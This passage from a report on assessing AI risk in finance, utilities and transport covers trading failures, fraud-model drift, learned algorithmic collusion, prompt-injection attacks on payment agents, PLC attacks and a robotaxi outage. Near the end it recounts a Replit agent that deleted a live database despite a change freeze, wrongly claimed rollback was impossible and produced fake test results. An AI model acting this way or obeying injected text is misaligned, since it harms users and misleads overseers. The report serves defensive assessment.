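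In late July 2012, Knight installed new code in the router incorrectly. When the market opened on August 1, some orders triggered the broken function, which kept sending more orders because it could not recognise when one had been filled. In 45 minutes, the router sent over 4 million orders while trying to fill 212 customer orders, and Knight lost more than $460 million.

The loss nearly bankrupted Knight, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). Finextra's *Knight Capital reaches $12m SEC settlement over IT meltdown* reports that the faulty orders disrupted the prices of more than 140 stocks. Investors rescued the firm, which later merged with a competitor, Getco.

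Knight had some warning before the market opened, when an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and an error. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them. The SEC also criticised the firm's earlier risk review, in which Knight had largely listed its existing controls and checked that they worked, instead of asking what would happen if the router malfunctioned.

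Model risk management would probably not have caught the problem behind this accident. The router filled orders and did not estimate anything, and SR 26-2 excludes rule-based software that has no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. A validator could have approved every forecasting model at Knight in July 2012 without looking at the router.

One missing control was a comparison between the orders entering the router and the orders leaving it. If Knight had set a limit of 100 outgoing orders for each customer order, the router would have stopped after at most 21,200 orders, about 0.5% of the number it sent. It would also have stopped an intruder who tried to flood the market through the router. A firm that lets an AI agent place trades needs a similar limit, preferably in separate software that the agent cannot change.

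### Drift without an attacker

The Covid-19 pandemic caused many models to drift at once. In a Bank of England survey in August 2020, about 35% of banks said the pandemic had made their machine-learning models perform worse. Unemployment rose and lenders let people pause their mortgage payments, so the patterns the models had learned no longer held. A borrower with no recorded missed payments might be in good financial health or have stopped paying with the lender's permission.

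Ongoing monitoring works well for this kind of failure. The banks could see that conditions had changed, and most of their customers' data changed in the same few months. No attacker was looking for weaknesses in the models, so a bank that recalibrated them could expect the improvement to last until conditions changed again.

### When many firms rely on similar models

A bank can validate its own model properly and still add to a wider problem. Suppose ten funds each use a model that tells them to sell $1 billion of shares on one day in ten. If the models are independent, the funds will sell $1 billion a day on average, and more than $3 billion on only about one day in 80. If all ten use the same model, the average is still $1 billion, but on one day in ten they will all try to sell a total of $10 billion at once.

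If ten funds each use a model that sells on one day in ten, each fund's validator would see the same result whether the models sell together or independently. A fund cannot tell from its own records that the models are selling together, and it may not know which models its competitors use. An attacker could also exploit the similarity between the models, because an input that fools one would fool all ten.

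In November 2024 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, warned that widespread use of the same AI models and data sources could make markets move together. It was also concerned about firms' dependence on a few suppliers. Andrew Bailey, who chairs the board and is governor of the Bank of England, told the G20 in August 2026 that the risks of the most advanced AI "will not respect national borders" (Fitzgerald, 2026, *New AI models pose risk to global financial system*).

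The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee has since examined what could happen when AI agents at different firms respond to similar information or deal with each other, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). The committee warned that these agents could make prices more volatile and put pressure on liquidity, the ease with which people can trade without moving the price.

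Economists have often found that markets work reasonably well even when individual traders are naive. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) points out that this finding depends on traders making independent errors. AI agents that run on the same model, or learned from similar data, may all make the same error, leaving nobody to trade against it.

These are mostly warnings about what could happen, with much less evidence about what has happened. A stress test, in which a regulator works out how firms would cope with a hypothetical shock, would help. Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026) reports that the Bank was considering one in October. Only a regulator could easily collect the necessary information from competing firms. Meanwhile, a bank can at least ask its supplier how many other banks use the same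 model, and plan what it would do if they all acted at once.

### Trading algorithms that learn to collude

Trading algorithms may also learn to compete less with each other without being told to. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) tested this in a simulated market.

In each round, two AI traders learned the true value of a new asset and chose how much to buy or sell. Some simulated investors placed random orders, others bought more when the price was low, and a market maker set the price. If both AI traders bought heavily on good news, they drove the price up and reduced their own profits. Both would earn more if they held back, but either could gain at the other's expense for a round by trading heavily.

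The traders used Q-learning, a method by which a program learns from trial and error. Each kept a table of how profitable it expected every order size to be in every situation. A situation consisted of the previous price, the previous asset's true value and the current asset's true value. With 31 prices, ten values and 15 order sizes, each table had 31 × 10 × 10 × 15 = 46,500 entries. After each round, the trader updated one entry:

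new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit + ρ × best estimate in the next situation)

Here α, set to 0.01, is the weight given to the latest result, and ρ, set to 0.95, is the value of future profit relative to present profit. The traders could not communicate. They chose their orders at random at first, then gradually moved to the ones with the highest estimates.

Dou and colleagues ran each experiment 1,000 times and stopped each run only when neither trader had changed its strategy for a million rounds. They measured collusion as:

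Δ = (π − πN) / (πM − πN)

In this formula, π is the traders' average profit, πN is what they would earn by competing normally, and πM is what they would earn as a perfect cartel. Δ is therefore 0 under normal competition and 1 under a perfect cartel. In a market with few random orders and many price-sensitive investors, Δ averaged about 0.75. The traders earned about 10% more than they would have by competing normally, compared with about 13% more for a perfect cartel.

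#### How the traders did it

In that market, the traders could tell from the previous price whether somebody had traded heavily. When the researchers forced one trader to do so for a single round, it made extra money at the other's expense. In the next round, both traded heavily and earned less than usual, which worked as a punishment. When the researchers repeated the experiment with the previous price hidden, Δ fell to zero. This is good evidence that the traders were using prices to deter each other from trading heavily.

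In a market with many random orders, the punishments disappeared, but the traders still made extra profits through what Dou and colleagues call "artificial stupidity". Sometimes a large order lost a lot of money through bad luck. The trader then lowered its estimate of that order's profit and rarely tried the order again, so the estimate stayed too low. After a lucky win, the trader repeated the order until the estimate became realistic. Both traders therefore ended up too cautious, and each profited from the other's caution.

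Other investors lost out in both markets. The more the traders colluded, the less prices reflected the assets' true values and the harder it was to trade without moving the price.

#### Whether it matters outside the simulation

Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to Dou and colleagues' use of the word "collusion", which he counted 322 times, including variants. To collude is to have a secret agreement, and their abstract says there was none. The objection is reasonable. It also matters legally, because Dou and colleagues note that competition authorities look for communication or shared intent, so the law may not cover what their traders did. But the effect on other investors is the same whatever the behaviour is called.

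This is a safety problem by the definitions used here, because nobody intended the harm. A security review would find no intruder, and a validator who examined only one trader would find a profitable model that did what its owner asked.

A practical objection is that the traders learned very slowly. They needed between 20 million and 50 billion rounds, which would take about eight months to 1,600 years at one round per second. Dou and colleagues reply that firms often train trading algorithms in simulated markets before using them in real ones. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, also found that a newer type of algorithm could learn faster. When two simulated companies used it to set prices for their products, it could reach collusion within 50,000 rounds. In 36% of the simulations, the algorithms learned to punish undercutting strongly enough to make a single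 round of it unprofitable.

Neither experiment shows that algorithms are colluding in real markets, where there are many more participants. Dou and colleagues found that collusion weakened as they added traders. Still, a firm could run copies of its algorithm against each other before using it, calculate Δ and see whether a forced deviation leads to punishment. This would not show how the algorithm would behave with a competitor's algorithm, which the firm probably could not test.

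### Fake colleagues and fake headlines

Criminals can also use AI to deceive people who are authorised to make payments. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong joined a video call with deepfakes (AI-generated imitations) of the chief financial officer and other colleagues. The employee made 15 transfers totalling HK$200 million, or about US$25 million. Arup later confirmed the fraud and said the criminals had not compromised its internal systems.

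The Arup case is hard for a bank to detect because an authorised employee was making the payments, so a check on passwords and devices would have found nothing wrong. The bank's best chance would be to notice unusual amounts or recipients, and Arup's would be to require a second person to confirm each large transfer by calling a number already on file.

A bank also has to test its identity checks with deepfakes, and repeat the tests as deepfakes improve. A voice check that mistakes one customer for another only once in 10,000 calls could still accept half of all cloned voices.

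Automated trading programs that act on news can be deceived in a similar way. In April 2013 hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted that explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. The S&P 500, an index of large US companies, then lost about $136 billion in value before recovering within minutes. Programs that trade on headlines probably contributed to the fall, although it is hard to separate their selling from that of people who believed the post.

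Something similar had happened by accident in September 2008, when a six-year-old article about United Airlines' bankruptcy reappeared online without a clear date. The airline's shares fell by about 75% before the exchange halted trading. A system that waited for a second, independent source would have been safer in both cases. But it would also react more slowly to real news, and speed is often the reason for trading automatically. A firm could reasonably let its system trade small amounts on one source and require two for larger amounts.

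### AI agents that can move money

An attacker who controls an AI agent can steal money without deceiving an employee. In March 2025 an intruder got into the control dashboard of AIXBT, an AI agent that posted about cryptocurrencies and had its own wallet, and made the agent send away about $100,000 in cryptocurrency. Training the model to recognise suspicious messages would not have helped much, because the instructions came through the dashboard its operators normally used.

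Attackers can also manipulate the agent itself. In November 2025 Microsoft researchers published an experiment with a simulated marketplace, in which AI agents bought goods and services from other agents for customers. When malicious sellers used prompt injection, three models, including GPT-4o, sent all payments to them. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted every attack in the experiment. These models are now old, and a simulation leaves out the fraud checks of a real payment system, but the results show that a bank's exposure can depend heavily on which model it chooses.

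An assessor should therefore check who can give the agent instructions as well as how well the model resists manipulation. A hard limit on payments, like the $50 limit on refunds, also reduces the possible loss, but the total depends on how often staff check the payments. With a limit of $1,000 a day and weekly checks, an attacker could take about $7,000 between checks.

### When a criminal causes the drift

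Unlike the customers in the pandemic, criminals try to confuse banks' models. If a fraud model blocks one method, they look for another. To a validator, the result can look like ordinary drift, because the payments no longer resemble the training data and the model catches less fraud. SR 26-2's list of possible reasons for a model to get worse includes changes in products, clients and market conditions, but not an adversary responding to the model.

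A large bank's usual statistics can hide criminals' exploitation of a weakness in its fraud model. Suppose a bank processes a million card payments a month, of which 1,000 are fraudulent. In January the model catches 800 of the frauds and misses 200, worth $200 each. It also blocks 4,000 genuine payments. By June, criminals have found a kind of payment that the model almost always approves, and they use it for 100 of the month's 1,000 frauds, at $2,000 each. The model catches only five of these, but still catches 80% of the other 900.

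| | January | June |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent payments | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Missed, older methods | 200 | 180 |
| Missed, new method | 0 | 95 |
| Genuine payments blocked | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Overall accuracy | 99.58% | 99.57% |
| Money lost to missed fraud | $40,000 | $226,000 |

Accuracy has fallen by about a hundredth of a percentage point, while losses have risen more than fivefold. The new method accounts for 84% of the money lost. Accuracy is a poor measure here because almost every payment is genuine. A model that approved everything would be 99.9% accurate, which is better than the bank's model in either month.

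The share of fraud that the model catches is a better measure, but it falls only from 80% to 72.5%. A validator might attribute the drop to drift and schedule retraining for the next quarter. If the bank instead measured dollar losses for each type of payment, the new method would be obvious immediately.

Checking payments at random would not help much. A random sample of 1,000 payments has less than a one in ten chance of including any of the 95 that the model missed. Auditors sometimes give larger amounts a greater chance of selection. If the average payment is $50, the bank handles $50 million a month, of which $190,000 is fraud that the new method misses. A sample of 1,000 chosen in proportion to value would include about four of the fraudulent payments it missed. Investigators would still have to recognise them as fraud, perhaps by asking the customers.

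#### Why the cause matters

The cause affects how quickly the bank has to act, even though the bank has to retrain the model in either case. Fraud investigators know that criminals adapt and may spot a new method long before a validator does, but the validator may be in another department.

Retraining can solve the problem for a while after ordinary drift, but after an attack, the criminals will start looking for a weakness in the retrained model. If they need two weeks to find one and the bank needs six weeks to fix it, they will have a working method for six weeks out of every eight, or 75% of the time. Cutting the bank's response time to one week would reduce this to a third of the time, while making the model slightly more accurate on last year's data might achieve much less.

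Retraining can make the model worse at detecting fraud. The bank learns about many frauds only when customers report them. If customers report 60 of the 95 fraudulent payments the model missed, the other 35 will go into the new training data labelled as genuine. The model could then learn that such payments are usually safe, particularly if the criminals also make many small, harmless payments of the same kind. This would be data poisoning, even though the criminals never had access to the bank's computers. Before retraining, the bank should investigate payments that resemble the reported frauds and leave out any it cannot classify.

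Some signs can help distinguish an attack from ordinary drift. Honest customers tend to change their behavior together, as when most of them spend more before Christmas. An attack is more likely to involve a small group of payments that changes sharply, often soon after the bank has updated its model. The amounts may be just below a limit, or the accounts may share a phone number. These signs are not proof, since ordinary prices such as $1,999 can also fall just below a limit. But a validator who sees them should call the fraud investigators before recording the change as drift.

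## Assessing AI in power, water and transport

A water company that suspects its AI is misjudging the chlorine dose has to act while people are drinking the water, whereas a bank that suspects fraud can hold the payment until the next morning.

Like the generator's owner, the water company depends on operational technology (OT). Programmable logic controllers (PLCs) do much of the work. These small, rugged computers read sensors and switch equipment on and off. A PLC in a treatment plant might check the chlorine level several times a second and adjust the dosing pump. If an AI system influences that PLC, the AI's errors can make people ill, so an assessor has to examine the physical process as well as the model.

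### Why a safe state comes before secrecy

Functional safety is the engineering discipline of making control systems bring a physical process to a safe state when something fails. In the water plant, a second controller with its own sensor could stop the dosing pump whenever the chlorine exceeded a limit. Engineers can estimate the protection it gives with a simple product:

overdoses per year = runaway doses per year × chance that the shutdown fails when needed

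If the dose rises out of control once a year and the shutdown fails 1 time in 200, customers will get an overdose about once in 200 years. IEC 61508, the main international standard for functional safety, defines four levels of reliability for such protection. A failure chance of 1 in 200 falls in the second level, which runs from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000.

This estimate assumes independent failures, as does the case for fitting the generator with a second sensor. An attacker who could reach both controllers would disable the shutdown first and then raise the dose.

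It would also be hard to show that an AI model could do the shutdown controller's job. By the same arithmetic as for the hospital's scan reader, the company would need about 600 tests without a failure to be 95% confident that the model fails less than 1 time in 200. Real runaways happen once a year, so nearly all of those tests would have to be simulated. CISA notes that AI systems may not meet the strict safety standards for critical infrastructure.

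Office security often puts confidentiality first. Plant engineers usually put it third, after keeping the process safe and keeping it running, because a leaked record of tank levels does less damage than an empty tank. Some office security measures can be dangerous in a control room. For example, locking an account after three wrong passwords makes sense for online banking, but it could prevent an operator from closing a valve in an emergency.

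Safety and availability can conflict too. Stopping the dosing pump is safe for a few hours if the plant has treated water in storage. Shutting down a power station protects the turbine but may leave a hospital on backup generators. An aircraft in flight has no safe "off" state. An assessor therefore needs to know each process's safe state, who it protects and how long it stays safe.

### Where AI fits in the Purdue model

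The Purdue model arranges a plant's computers in levels, from the physical equipment at the bottom to the company's offices at the top. CISA sorts existing and potential uses of AI by these levels. The table applies CISA's levels to the water plant.

| Level | In the water plant | Possible use of AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0: Field devices | Chlorine sensor, dosing pump | The sensors supply data for training models |
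| 1: Local controllers | The PLC that sets the dose | A small, pre-trained model detects anomalies or helps to keep the process in a safe state |
| 2: Local supervision | Control-room screens | A model warns operators of early signs of a fault |
| 3: Site-wide supervision | The store of past readings | A model predicts when pumps will need maintenance or advises operators |
| 4 and 5: Business networks | Work orders, billing, email | Language models and agents help with office work or analyse data exported from the plant |

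The generator forecaster from CISA's example belongs on level 3. According to CISA, companies typically use predictive models on levels 0 to 3 and language models on levels 4 and 5.

Mistakes on the lower levels have physical effects sooner, and outsiders can reach the upper levels more easily. The traditional defence is to restrict traffic between levels, so that someone who breaks into the email system cannot send commands to a pump. AI can weaken this separation because a model on level 3 may be trained on data from sensors on level 0, run in a supplier's cloud and send recommendations to a screen on level 2.

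An assessor should record both the level where a system runs and the lowest level its output can affect. A chatbot that summarises work orders is an office tool. If the company also lets it change the chlorine target, the chatbot can affect level 0 from an office network, and anyone who can inject text into a work order may be able to change the target too.

### What the nine agencies advise

CISA's December 2025 guidance defines safety as functional safety only, so an AI system could do serious harm without causing a safety failure under that definition. For example, a model that forecasts demand badly might lead a power company to cut power to a street where somebody relies on a home ventilator. An engineer might find no functional safety failure, because every breaker worked correctly, but the outage would be a safety failure under the broader definition used here.

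CISA's list of ten risks covers more than its definition suggests. Only one of them, cybersecurity, is mainly about attackers, and most of the rest are ways for AI to fail by accident. In the water plant, some of the ten could look like this:

- Drift: the company starts drawing water from a different river, and the model keeps recommending the old dose.
- False alarms: operators shut down a sound pump, or develop alarm fatigue.
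- Lost skills: after five years of letting AI set the dose, operators no longer remember how to do it by hand.
- Invented outputs: a language model reports a plausible chlorine reading that no sensor ever took.
- Attacks on the AI: someone poisons its training data, or hides instructions in a maintenance document that it will read.

CISA wants companies to compare the number of false alarms with the number of real faults. Suppose a company has 1,000 pumps and two develop a fault each month. A model that catches both faults and wrongly flags only 1% of the healthy pumps would still raise about 12 alarms, ten of them false.

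#### The warning about language models

CISA's firmest advice is that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology, citing the risk of invented answers. It also points out that developers usually build some randomness into these models, so the same question can get different answers, and that auditors may struggle to work out why a model gave a particular answer.

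Language models have improved a great deal since December 2025, but the warning still seems right. Better models make fewer mistakes on average, but using one in a shutdown system requires evidence about how it handles rare emergencies and attackers who choose its inputs. Conventional shutdown logic is also simple enough for an engineer to check line by line.

Deciding what counts as making a safety decision is harder. Suppose an operator asks a chatbot how long a relief valve can stay closed, and follows its answer. Formally, the operator made the decision, but if they had no time or means to check the answer, the chatbot in effect made it. An assessor should therefore treat this as a safety use.

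#### One-way data, human approval and fallback

CISA prefers designs in which the plant sends data out to the AI and the AI has no standing connection back into the plant. A company can enforce this with a one-way gateway, a device that only lets data out. An intruder who took over the AI in the supplier's cloud could not use the gateway to reach the pumps. But the plant could still send the AI false readings, and a person could still act on bad advice from the AI.

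Human approval is CISA's main safeguard when AI outputs feed back into operations. CISA recommends limiting AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. Approval works best for slow decisions, such as whether to replace a pump next week. It is much less useful when a turbine could break apart within seconds, because conventional automatic protection has to act first.

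Companies should also decide in advance when to stop using the AI and return to conventional automation or manual control. At the water plant, the company might switch whenever the AI's recommended dose differs by more than 10% from the dose given by a simple formula based on flow. This rule would work for drift and for many attacks, and operators could apply it without knowing the cause. An attacker who knew the rule could keep the difference at 9%, so the company would still need the separate chlorine limit.

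CISA also advises companies to log the AI's actions under an identity separate from those of people and other machines. After a bad dose, investigators could tell whether the order came from the AI's account or an employee's. They would still have to find out whether someone had manipulated the AI or stolen its login.

The guidance is voluntary, and CISA acknowledges that current international AI standards are mostly written for office IT. The guidance is a good list of controls to consider, but a company cannot cite it as proof that a particular system is safe.

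### The robotaxis that waited for help

An AI system operating in the physical world failed publicly in San Francisco on December 20, 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses, nearly a third of the utility's customers in the city. Traffic lights went dark, and many driverless taxis from Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, stopped where they were, some in the middle of intersections as other cars swerved around them. Waymo suspended its service.

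Waymo had planned for dark traffic lights. According to Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025), its cars treat them as four-way stops but occasionally ask for confirmation that they are making the safest choice. Waymo said its cars successfully handled 7,000 dark signals that day. However, so many cars asked for confirmation at about the same time that some had to wait for a reply, and they blocked traffic while they waited.

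Waymo's own account of the outage, *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), attributes the city-wide gridlock primarily to the scale of the power cut and the number of disabled lights. That may be true, but the 7,000 successes do not show how much of the gridlock Waymo caused. Readers would also need to know how many of its cars stalled, where and for how long.

This kind of backlog can grow quickly. Suppose the remote staff can answer 1,200 requests an hour, and the cars normally send 600 but send 3,000 in a power cut. After an hour, 1,800 requests are unanswered, and a car that joins the queue then will wait an hour and a half. Each car could pass every test when tested alone, because the problem only appears when hundreds of cars need help at once.

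Asking a person for confirmation is a sensible precaution for a small fleet, and Waymo introduced its confirmation process early in its deployment. It later said it was adapting the process to its current scale. *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2025), a Reuters analysis, reports that the autonomous-vehicle specialists Missy Cummings and Philip Koopman think operators should need additional permits once their fleets pass a certain size. Koopman said the stalled cars would have been a problem in an earthquake.

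The outage also shows why an assessor should ask who a safe state protects. Stopping usually keeps a robotaxi's own passengers safe, but many robotaxis stopped in intersections can hold up ambulances and fire engines, which may endanger other people in the city.

#### Did the repair solve the problem?

Waymo's immediate fix was a software update that tells its cars when there is a regional power cut, so that they can cross intersections with dark traffic lights more decisively. ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International reports that the company also planned to improve its emergency procedures and keep coordinating with the city. The update deals with dark traffic lights, but cars can get stuck for other reasons.

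In November 2026 Waymo paused its San Francisco service again after several cars caused traffic jams on flooded streets (Campbell, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, 2026). The same week, California's Department of Motor Vehicles ordered the company to stop driving on freeways because of an "imminent hazard". Waymo said the order followed encounters with construction zones on Highway 101 (KTVU, *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'*, 2026). Three months earlier, a different state regulator had approved an expansion of Waymo's service (Sinkewicz, *Waymo gets regulatory approval to scale up robotaxi service across California*, 2026).

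Despite these incidents, the cars are not necessarily worse drivers than people. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) notes that Waymo's data show significantly fewer crashes with serious injuries than for human drivers. The article also describes a CNN investigation that found disruptions to emergency services. A crash rate per mile does not measure these disruptions, because a car can delay an ambulance without crashing.

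Nobody attacked Waymo on December 20, and a review of its cybersecurity might have found nothing wrong. But an attacker could now try to block the streets by cutting power to the traffic lights, without touching Waymo's computers. In 2023, activists in San Francisco had already exploited robotaxis' caution on a small scale by putting traffic cones on their bonnets, which made the cars stop.

### When the safety system is the target

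Engineers install safety controllers in case everything else fails, which also makes the controllers attractive targets. In 2017, in an incident that involved no AI, attackers broke into a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia and reached its Triconex safety controllers, made by Schneider Electric. The attackers' software, Triton, was the first publicly known malware built to reprogram such controllers.

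The attackers moved from the company's network to a workstation engineers used to program the safety system's controllers. The controllers had a physical key switch that could block changes to their programs, but the plant had left it in the position that allowed changes, so the Triton malware could load its own code onto them.

The attack failed because of a check designed to catch accidental faults. Each Triconex controller runs its program on three processors and compares them, in case one develops a fault. Triton's changes caused a mismatch, and the controllers shut the plant down. An attacker who had made the same change correctly on all three processors might have passed the check, much as Eve's forged message passes Bob's check.

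After the plant's first shutdown, in June, engineers looked for an equipment fault and restarted the plant. Investigators discovered the Triton malware only after a second shutdown in August, so for about two months the attackers benefited from the assumption that a safety system had malfunctioned. In 2020 the US government linked Triton to a Russian state research institute.

#### Attacks on controllers in 2026

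More recent attackers have used a simpler method. The FBI's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), an advisory issued with six other US agencies, describes a campaign that has disrupted PLCs since at least March 2026. The victims included water, energy and local government organisations.

The attackers found PLCs that were directly accessible from the internet and poorly configured. They connected with the manufacturers' own programming software, copied the files that tell each PLC what to do, and changed or deleted parts of them. They also falsified what operators saw on their screens. Some victims suffered disruption and financial losses.

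In some cases the changes disabled shutdown and alarm logic, so equipment could become unsafe without triggering an alarm. At one organisation, the attackers kept the code the rest of the process needed but added instructions that overrode its safe operating limits. An operator who checked only whether the equipment was still running might not have noticed the changes.

After getting in, the attackers in this campaign first copied the victims' files, which would have shown them which instructions to change. Secrecy is therefore not always the lowest priority. An assessor can reasonably rank a leak of old tank readings below a loss of water pressure, but the plant's control programs and network diagrams need much stronger protection than those readings.

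The FBI advises owners to take their PLCs off the open internet. For PLCs made by Rockwell Automation, it also recommends turning the physical mode switch to "run", a setting that a remote attacker cannot change even with a stolen password. The Saudi plant had neglected much the same precaution.

### Attacks made with AI and attacks on AI

News reports often use "AI attack" both for criminals using AI to attack a plant and for criminals attacking a plant's own AI. Each can happen without the other, and they need different assessments.

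| | The attacker uses AI | The attacker does not use AI |
|---|---|---|
| The target is a conventional controller | AI-written scripts for Siemens PLCs, 2026 | Triton, 2017 |
| The target is an AI system | An AI tool generates false sensor readings to mislead a maintenance model (hypothetical) | Traffic cones on robotaxis, 2023 |

The best-documented recent case of the first kind appears in *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), which NSA and four other agencies issued in August. The attackers found poorly protected Siemens PLCs through internet scanning services and used AI to write scripts that combined public information about the PLCs' weaknesses with an open-source software library. The scripts could read and rewrite a PLC's memory and programs while looking like legitimate monitoring tools. The targets included Siemens' safety controllers.

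The agencies believe the attackers were mostly exploring networks and preparing for later attacks. *U.S. Agencies Warn of Hackers Actively Attacking Siemens S7 PLCs*, from the Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI, also describes the activity as reconnaissance and testing rather than confirmed destructive attacks. Drives & Controls (2026) reports that cyberattacks hit water utilities in at least seven US states around the same time, but this does not show that AI helped carry them out.

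According to the NSA, AI greatly reduces the time and expertise needed to write working attack tools for industrial equipment. This lowers the cost of an attempt (C), so even a small waterworks that has never bought AI should raise its exploitability ratings. Ordinary protections still help, such as blocking internet access to its PLCs, changing default passwords and installing security updates.

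Attacks on AI matter only to companies that use it, and there is much less public evidence of them from industrial plants. Both 2026 advisories concern attacks on controllers, not on AI models. As with clinical AI, the lack of known attacks is only mildly reassuring, particularly because few plants let AI control equipment.

An attack on a conventional controller can also become an attack on AI. The FBI found attackers falsifying what operators saw on their screens. If intruders falsify the chlorine reading in the water plant in the same way, the AI may read the false value and report no problem. The company needs an independent check, like the mechanic who listens to the generator's bearing.

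### Resilience as an aim for both

A water company that has lost control of its chlorine dose may not learn the cause for weeks, and its customers need water in the meantime. Resilience, the ability to keep essential services going during a disruption and to recover afterwards, is attractive mainly because it applies whatever the cause.

*Load-Bearing*, a 2026 paper by Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues for building resilience into infrastructure before it depends on AI. Utilities began connecting their systems to the internet in the 1990s and have struggled with cyberattacks ever since. The authors think that companies are repeating this pattern with AI and that the stakes are higher. They write that a failed AI model at a bank might send someone an unnecessary fraud alert, whereas one at a utility could cut off power or water.

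They also point out that while infrastructure increasingly relies on AI, AI relies on data centres, which need electricity, water and telecommunications. Suppose a power company uses a cloud-based AI tool to plan how to restore the grid after a blackout. If the data centre loses power too and its backup generators run out of fuel, the company will lose the tool while it is still trying to restore the grid.

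AI may also gradually replace the people who could step in when it fails. Pendleton and colleagues want companies and governments to act now because changes will become more expensive once AI is part of everything. This seems persuasive, since a company can cheaply keep its existing manual controls but would have to pay to reinstall them and retrain staff later. Their comparison with banks is less convincing, because a software failure in finance can nearly destroy a company, as one did to Knight Capital in 45 minutes.

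#### Who could run a plant by hand?

In 2026, the SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training organisation, surveyed 696 industrial practitioners. Only 15% said they could fully sustain safe production of critical processes by hand for more than 48 hours without their central control systems (Zorz, 2026, *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack*). Another 34% said they could partially do so, and 40% did not know.

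Security chiefs were far more confident. All who answered said their plants would keep running if attackers compromised the company's whole office network, though 62% expected to rely temporarily on manual controls. This sample was smaller and the two groups answered slightly different questions, but the gap is still concerning. Security chiefs reported that only 58% of their exercises required the participation of the plant managers, engineers and operators who would have to keep the plants running.

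The 15% figure describes a plant that has lost its central controls, which is worse than losing only an AI adviser. If the water plant's dosing model fails, operators can often go back to conventional automation. They have to run the plant by hand when they can no longer trust that automation either, as at the plants where attackers rewrote the PLCs.

Results also vary by sector. In a survey of water facilities, the SANS Institute found that 61% had tested and confirmed that they could operate manually, while 39% could not or were unsure. That question did not set a 48-hour minimum, so the two surveys are compatible. Many plants may be able to operate manually for a few hours but not for 48.

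Muncaster (2026) reports in *OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds* that a third of organisations in the larger survey were adopting AI or automation to make up for a lack of staff. In the same survey, 68% said that losing one or two key people would delay or seriously endanger their response to an incident. Replacing those people with AI could reduce a plant's running costs but make it harder to recover from an incident.

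The OT Cyber Coalition's *The Missing Pillar of AI Security* (November 2026) argues that resilience should be a central aim of US policy on AI security. The coalition is an industry group whose founding members include companies that sell security products, so it has an interest in higher spending. It held four roundtables with nearly 70 participants and made 18 recommendations on basic cybersecurity, AI-based defences and resilience during disruptions. The paper also cites the 15% figure from the SANS survey.

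The security consultant John Strand calls the recommendations great advice that companies needed 15 or 20 years ago. He objects in The IT Nerd's *New report urges stronger OT security* (2026) that companies cannot easily replace many old systems, or in some cases even isolate them without disrupting essential services. This is a good reason to test manual operation one pump or one shift at a time, rather than wait until all the equipment is replaced. The survey gives some support for practice. Among organisations that tested their plans at least once a year and fully included industrial systems in them, 46% expected to restore their most critical facility within a day, compared with 27% of all respondents. These are the organisations' own estimates, and well-run companies may simply be more likely to test.

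#### What resilience leaves out

Resilience does little for irreversible losses, such as stolen intellectual property and injuries to workers. In the SANS survey, the share of respondents reporting theft of intellectual property rose from 6% in 2025 to 31% in 2026. A company can restore a stolen control program from a backup within an hour, but the thief still has a copy. The share who said an incident had affected safety rose from 8% to 13%.

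A recovery plan also works only if someone notices the problem. If a drifting model recommends slightly too little chlorine, the water keeps flowing and every availability measure looks normal while customers fall ill. An attacker who wanted to cause harm without being noticed would aim for the same result.

Switching to the fallback may not be enough after an attack. Suppose the company turns off its dosing model and returns to the PLC, but an intruder has already altered the PLC's safety limits. The service would keep running, but under a more dangerous controller. Even if the company restored a clean program, the intruder could return through the same connection, so the company would still have to find out how the intruder got in.

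Resilience targets can also hide decisions about who is harmed first. PCAST, a council that advises the US president, has proposed minimum levels of service for critical infrastructure, along with research to help the country prepare for both attacks and accidents. If the minimum were 20 litres of water per person per day, a water company could meet it and might keep most households going, but a dialysis clinic would have to stop treating patients because a single session can use more than 100 litres.

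## Classifying failures of AI agents that look like both

In most of the cases so far, an investigator with complete records could tell whether anybody meant to cause the failure. With AI agents, even complete records may not be enough to tell, because an agent can, without anyone wanting it to, do what a burglar or a resentful employee would do.

Classifying failures by intent breaks down in different ways when an agent destroys data it was allowed to access, hacks into another organisation without being told to, or follows instructions that an outsider planted for it to read.

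### A deleted database

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, was building an application with an AI agent from Replit, a maker of software development tools. He had told the agent to change nothing without permission. According to his posts at the time, it deleted the live database anyway, including the records of 1,206 executives and nearly 1,200 companies.

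The agent told Lemkin that a rollback (a return to an earlier saved version) would not work. This was wrong, and Lemkin got the data back, so the lasting loss was some working time and much of his trust in the product. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and promised to separate live databases from development databases.

Nobody attacked Lemkin, so this was a safety failure under the definitions used here. But an investigator who had only the database log would see a valid account deleting everything during a freeze on changes, and a sacked employee could leave the same entry. Lemkin also complained that the agent produced fake data and false test results, which would look like a cover-up if an employee had done it.

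### Agents that left their test environments

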